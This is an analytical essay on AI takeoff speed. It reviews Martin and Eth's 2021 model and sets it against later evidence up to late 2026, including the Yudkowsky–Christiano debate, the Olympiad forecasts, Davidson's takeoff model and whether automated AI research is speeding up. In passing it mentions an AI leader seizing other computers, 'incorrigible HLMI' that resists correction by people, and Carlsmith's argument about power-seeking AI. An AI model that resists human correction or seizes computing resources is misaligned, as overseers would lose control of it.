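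HLMI is more likely to be distributed if AI systems can easily trade improvements, such as pieces of code or things they have learned. Yudkowsky thought the AI designs of 2013 were so varied that an AI could more easily relearn something from the original data than import it from another AI. He respected Hanson's argument that successful methods would drive out most of this variety. Large gains from extra hardware favour the leader, which can extend its lead by buying more computers with its profits or by seizing other computers.

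The speed of takeoff has more influence on imitation and secrecy. If copying a successful project is easier than making the original discovery, laggards can catch up, but a very fast leader may pull away before they do. Secrecy depends on whether a project gains more by selling an innovation or by keeping it. Yudkowsky's example of gaining more by selling is the novelist Stephen King, who sells each book to hundreds of thousands of readers. The owner of a discovery that speeds up AI research can instead use it to make the next discovery, and has more reason to keep it secret if the returns come quickly.

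Finally, leaders may absorb or eliminate their rivals. Martin and Eth group this factor with those that depend on speed, but the causes they give for it are incorrigible HLMI, which resists correction by people, and a race between projects.

In this model, an explosion need not concentrate power, because progress could accelerate everywhere at once. Suppose one project is a month behind another. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 6 per cent ahead. If capability doubles every week, with the same one-month gap, the leader is about 20 times as capable. But if imitation speeds up as much as research, the gap shrinks from a month to 14 hours, and the leader is again 6 per cent ahead.

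Martin and Eth expected something in between. They thought a fast takeoff would speed up AI research more than human society, which would make concentration of power more likely, though how much more was very uncertain. Yudkowsky thought that large enough returns on self-improvement would produce a single winner almost regardless of the other factors. In his deliberately extreme example, a simple trick gives its discoverer superintelligence within five seconds, and no rival is likely to find it in that time. The argument is sound for returns that large, but the model's explosion node is only yes or no, so it cannot distinguish this case from an explosion that takes several years.

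The kind of explosion may also affect how concentrated power becomes. According to Forethought's later analysis, *Three types of intelligence explosion*, an explosion through software alone would concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, while one that involved the whole industrial base would spread it more widely. Martin and Eth include separate software and hardware paths to an explosion, but they do not apply this distinction to the question of who holds HLMI.

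### The four positions

Martin and Eth summarized their understanding of three people's public views, and added a general sceptic.

| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth | Roughly hyperbolic, with no significant intermediate doublings | Roughly hyperbolic, with complete intermediate doublings of about a year | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
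| HLMI is distributed | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Martin and Eth did not list the node answers behind each column, but the model's rules narrow them down. For Yudkowsky, all three conditions for a software explosion hold, so growth is hyperbolic. The jump he expects puts one project ahead of the others, so HLMI is not distributed.

Christiano's column has the same answers about the explosion but no jump, so several projects can reach HLMI at about the same time. The explosion still gives the leaders some advantage, so HLMI stays distributed only if imitation and trade in improvements keep up with faster research.

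For Hanson, both paths to an explosion must fail. His account includes something like the hardware path, since he expected a faster-growing economy to put more resources into computers and improve them faster. But he expected this to lead to another constant doubling time, not to ever shorter ones. His "weeks to months" is slower than the module's starting point of days to weeks, so the adjustment for difficulty must make the estimate slower. The high fixed costs of brain emulation should also count against distribution, so the "yes" in the last row requires sharing and imitation to outweigh them.

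The sceptic's column is the hardest to derive. A doubling time of two years is 52 times as long as one of two weeks. The probability of a doubling time of two years or more is only about 4 per cent under the invented spread used earlier, before any adjustment for difficulty. The sceptic must therefore think that AI will be extremely hard to improve, or that farming and industry are the wrong precedents. The second view is reasonable, but the post describes no node for it.

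### A missing link between the jump and growth

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect an explosion, but the table shows different paths of economic growth for them, and the written rules do not explain why. According to the post, the discontinuity module affects both of the later modules, yet the post lists only the explosion, the difficulty of improvements and the upper limit to intelligence as inputs to Takeoff Speed. If there is an explosion, growth is hyperbolic, and the text gives no rule for whether that growth includes complete one-year doublings.

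The natural repair, an arrow from the discontinuity module to Takeoff Speed, would not be enough. Christiano's intermediate doublings happen largely before HLMI, as weaker AI speeds up the economy. Martin and Eth define the new doubling time as the one after HLMI has matured but before growth reaches physical limits, perhaps the fastest the economy ever achieves. Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree completely about that period and still disagree about the years before it, which Christiano's test for a slow takeoff measures.

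A jump does not always remove the intermediate doublings either, because the explosion in the model can start some time after the jump. Once AI has jumped to HLMI, the economy could double in four years and then in one before the explosion starts. Yudkowsky's column therefore requires a third answer, that the explosion starts soon after the jump, but the model has no node for this.

The gap matters more once people put numbers into the model. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), the project's summary report, describes a first software version that can take probability estimates. If that software follows the post's list of inputs, raising the probability of a jump will change the forecast of who holds HLMI but not the forecast of economic growth.

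### One scale for intelligence, capability and usefulness

Throughout the model, Martin and Eth treat intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as roughly the same quantity. They acknowledge that no single measure covers all three, and cite Karnofsky, who doubted in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* that anyone could graph AI's "impressiveness" without a fierce dispute over what the vertical axis meant. He had seen one AI researcher call a result huge and another call the same result minor. AI also acquires abilities in a different order from humans. Programs beat the best chess players long before they could reliably tell photos of dogs from photos of cats.

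Martin and Eth gave what they called a cartoonish example of the problem. In it, ten times the computing power raises a future language model's accuracy on some test from 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent, which cuts its errors to a tenth, exactly on trend. But the first model can plan only a day ahead and does little more than write news articles, while the second can plan a year ahead and run companies and governments. Economic usefulness therefore jumps enormously without any jump in test performance.

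They did not say why usefulness might rise so steeply, but the length of tasks could explain it. If a job takes 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish about one job in 23,000. At 99.9 per cent, it will finish 37 per cent of them. Real systems can often notice and correct their mistakes, which would make the difference smaller.

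The example affects the node on whether an AI with slightly less computing power than HLMI is much less capable. Martin and Eth wanted "capable" to mean economically useful, but the available evidence came from test scores. They thought researchers might get no direct evidence about usefulness until AI was much closer to HLMI. A smooth curve of test scores is therefore weak evidence against a jump in economic usefulness.

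The single scale also hides differences between the model's questions. An explosion depends on how good AI is at AI research, while economic growth depends on how useful it is for other work. Either ability could leap while the other rises steadily. If AI became an excellent researcher before it could do most other jobs, capability might explode while the economy hardly changed for a time, but the module would already have switched to hyperbolic growth.

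Slow adoption could have the same effect. Martin and Eth acknowledged that regulation and slow political processes might lengthen the new doubling time or bring periods of stagnation, even while AI progress accelerated. So might cost disease, in which services whose productivity barely grows become steadily more expensive relative to everything else. Martin and Eth relied on the estimate's wide spread to allow for such delays. But these obstacles only slow growth, while a wider spread also makes very fast growth more likely, so the middle of the estimate should shift toward slower growth too. The explosion branch has no such spread, because the module goes straight from exploding capability to a hyperbolic economy.

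## 2021 to 2026: what later models and evidence say about each question

The MTAIR team planned to feed experts' probabilities into Monte Carlo simulations, which draw random values for all the nodes thousands of times and count how often each outcome occurs. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last of the sequence's eight posts, describes the team's progress. An expert's date for HLMI is of little use if the expert means something different by HLMI, so the team began with concepts instead of numbers. Participants sorted cards bearing AI terms into piles, added cards for anything missing and explained their choices, a method borrowed from sociology and anthropology. The team had tried this only internally and had no clear way to summarize the results. It thought the map might be more valuable than any numbers.

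The June 2022 summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, came with software that could accept probabilities, but the team seems never to have published a takeoff module with probabilities filled in. Its later paper, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, instead modelled Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI will cause a catastrophe if six propositions all hold. Carlsmith's own estimates gave a probability of 5 per cent. As the team added more uncertainty to each of the six estimates, the median result fell to about 0.75 per cent, while the mean hardly changed. Martin and Eth's software path to an explosion also needs several conditions to hold at once, so anyone who puts uncertain estimates into it could see the same fall in the median and wrongly conclude that an explosion is less likely. A separate project, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative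 Artificial Intelligence Risks*, has since tried to automate this kind of modelling.

### A jump near the human level

On 14 September 2021, in the same month that Martin and Eth published their post, Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's 2018 essay section by section in an online chat, and the two then argued directly. The transcript came out that November. The map had captured their dispute well, since two of its four columns belong to Yudkowsky and Christiano.

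Yudkowsky argued that a small change to a chimpanzee's brain design had made physics and spaceflight possible at once, so some small steps in design must bring very wide abilities. This argument is close to the model's questions about missing gears and the number of breakthroughs left. He also again compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction.

Other cruxes, such as investment, have no obvious place in Martin and Eth's module on jumps. Christiano thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, far surpassed earlier programs because a large laboratory had entered a field previously led by individual programmers. He expected companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI before HLMI, leaving few large improvements that anyone could make cheaply. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research instead rose from 100 billion dollars to a trillion in a single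 year.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about regulation. Yudkowsky expected it to keep imperfect AI out of most of the economy, so output would stay near its trend until far more powerful AI arrived. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build the factories, robots and power lines that AI made profitable. This disagreement explains much of why they expected such different economies before HLMI, but the 2021 model accounts for regulatory obstacles only through the spread of its growth estimate.

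The debate seems to have moved some of its audience towards Yudkowsky. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a slow takeoff, in Christiano's sense, at 69 per cent, down about 4 per cent after the debate. In a simple survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer moved from 5 to 7.

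### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a disagreement that events could settle soon. They eventually chose whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gives his probability as 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's as 16. By the simplest scoring, a gold would double Yudkowsky's credibility relative to Christiano's, and no gold would raise Christiano's relative to Yudkowsky's by about a tenth (92 ÷ 84). Christiano later set out his conditions on a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Developers had to build the system before the contest, it had to work within the students' limit of 4.5 hours a day, and only complete solutions would count.

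In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems. That was a gold-medal score, which 67 of the 630 students also reached, according to Entrepreneur's *‘Astonishing’: AI Models From Google, OpenAI Win Gold Medals* (2025). Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won.

He had also said beforehand that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 per cent to perhaps 50, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 per cent to about 40. Both increases would be somewhat smaller if the AI could not solve the hardest problem. Neither system solved the sixth problem, which counted as the hardest under his rule. But he thought a gold would be little evidence of whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had no trend to extrapolate.

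The results look more like a quick climb than a jump. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that DeepMind's systems solved four problems in 2024, but people had to translate the questions into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 DeepMind used a single model that worked from the ordinary text within the time limit. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that both companies used general-purpose models instead of systems built for mathematics. But the research group Epoch AI argued in *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO* that AI was already performing at about this level. In May, for instance, Google had announced that its Deep Think system could solve a medium-hard problem from that year's US olympiad.

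In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The best AI results in three successive years were therefore four, five and six problems. This crude count leaves out the gains in speed and generality between 2024 and 2025. But the pace surprised Christiano, who shortly before the 2025 contest had put public progress in AI mathematics near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

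### Is usefulness jumping?

In its April 2025 paper on AGI safety, Google DeepMind considered the specific arguments for a discontinuity and found them weak. It rated the argument from threshold effects the strongest, in which a small gain in some underlying ability makes a large difference once that ability passes a certain point. DeepMind assumed that AI's abilities improve continuously with the inputs to AI research, such as computing power and researchers' effort. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, because AI could make those inputs grow faster.

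In 2021 Martin and Eth had test scores but almost no data on economic usefulness. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) added some by giving AI agents real paid freelance projects and counting how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for the new Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

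This steep rise is not yet a break in the trend by the standard of AI Impacts, which counted only leaps worth at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. If the best score had risen in a straight line from 2.5 to 21 per cent over a year and then leapt to 41.3 per cent overnight, the leap would have been worth about 13 months of progress. If the odds of success had instead been growing exponentially, it would have been worth about five months.

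The index could hardly have registered a larger jump, because even a rise from 21 per cent to the maximum of 100 per cent would equal little more than four years of progress on the straight-line trend. With that ceiling and only one year of history, the index can show that usefulness is rising very fast, but it cannot show a discontinuity of the size that AI Impacts looked for.

### An explosion without a jump

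In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a model in which takeoff could be very fast without any sudden jumps. He measured progress in effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He defined takeoff as the period between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily do all of it. He guessed that training the later AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the earlier one. In the model, AI does more and more of the research on chips and algorithms during takeoff, which shortens it by a factor of about 2.5.

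Davidson's central estimate was a takeoff of about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that, according to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. He put the probability of a takeoff of less than a year at about 25 per cent, or about 15 per cent if progress was continuous throughout.

If effective compute grows fivefold a year, for example, a 10,000-fold gap takes nearly six years to cross. At a hundredfold a year, which Davidson thought possible, it takes two. The gap could also be far smaller. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and an AI model three times as large needs roughly ten times the training compute. If compute grew a hundredfold a year, AI would cross that tenfold gap in six months.

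Davidson's model is now partly out of date. He assumed that training HLMI would take about 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. He noted that if the requirement were 100,000 times smaller, his probability of a takeoff within a year would rise to about 40 per cent.

### The threshold for a software explosion

Eth returned to the subject with Davidson in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper for the research organization Forethought. They asked whether progress would keep accelerating without more chips once AI could do all the work of AI research. The answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

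More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further, but each improvement takes more effort to find. If r is above the threshold of 1, the extra researchers outweigh the extra difficulty and progress speeds up. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 1.2, the next two doublings take about 5.3 and 4.8 months, and infinitely many doublings would take about four and a half years in total. If r is 0.8, the next two take about 7.1 and 8.5 months, and progress keeps slowing.

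This closes a gap in the 2021 module, which had no node for research capacity. In the growth equation used earlier to test that module, g equals 1 − 1/r, so the two thresholds coincide. Eth and Davidson concluded from past rates of algorithmic progress that r could well be above one, though the evidence is uncertain. They also looked at two things that could slow progress, the time needed to train a new model and the computing power needed for experiments, and thought AI researchers might find ways around both.

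The need for experiments is the more serious objection. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI developers from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far research labor can replace computing power. In one version of their analysis, it can replace a good deal. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two have to grow together, and a vast workforce of AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. Because the result depends on how the analysis treats experiments, the bottleneck that Martin and Eth identified in 2021 remains a crux.

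### AI research by AI in 2026

AI developers have begun publishing internal evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working unaided, completed 46 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

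If agents instantly did 46 per cent of all research work and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.85 times as fast. The actual gain may be much smaller, because OpenAI's figure covers only tasks of one length that researchers chose to hand over, and people still have to check the results for failures.

The AI Futures Project (November 2026), a forecasting group, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is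 already speeding up research at one laboratory.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) gave six recent models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any of them. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. An explosion would need AI that can develop new ideas, improve on its first attempts and recognize which findings matter. A single estimate of how much AI speeds up research also cannot show that r is above one, because r depends on whether each gain brings the next one sooner. AI could double the speed of research once and then run into harder problems or a shortage of chips.

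### Economic growth

So far there is no sign of a new growth mode. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 (Axios, November 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*), which would double output in about 16 years. Output per hour rose over the past year at the low end of its range for the last two years (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, November 2026, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

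In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised US output by about 0.3 per cent, or about 0.6 per cent including the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large", so most of the measured effect comes from spending on AI rather than from work that AI does.

This tests very little of the 2021 model, whose growth estimates apply after HLMI has matured. Slow adoption would further delay any effect on growth. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, but thought companies would need about ten years to put it to work on nearly all of them, assuming it was safe to use. Yudkowsky predicted ordinary growth before HLMI.

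Christiano's view is more likely to be proved wrong, because he expected weaker AI to transform the economy first. If world output grew by 3 per cent in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by about 37 per cent in both 2027 and 2028 to double over the four years. If the AI Futures Project is right about the dates, and one-year doublings follow soon after, there will be no time for the four-year doubling that Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires before the first one-year doubling. His prediction could still come true if HLMI arrives later, or if slow adoption delays the first one-year doubling for long enough.

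### One leader or many

The leading developers were close together in late 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, on 28 October (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026). Three weeks later, the tester's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) placed Google's newest model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. This matches Martin and Eth's "distributed" answer, in which several developers are near the front and others follow by imitation.

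Computing power is much less evenly spread. Epoch AI (November 2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Such a gap matters more if AI takes over AI research, because imitators who copy a published method would still need the chips to run AI researchers.

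Public rankings also leave out models that developers have not released. When OpenAI announced its Olympiad result in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would not be released for "many months", according to Axios. The leading laboratories still have stronger models than those they sell. A developer can use such a model in its own research long before a rival can test or imitate it, so its real lead may be months longer than the rankings show.
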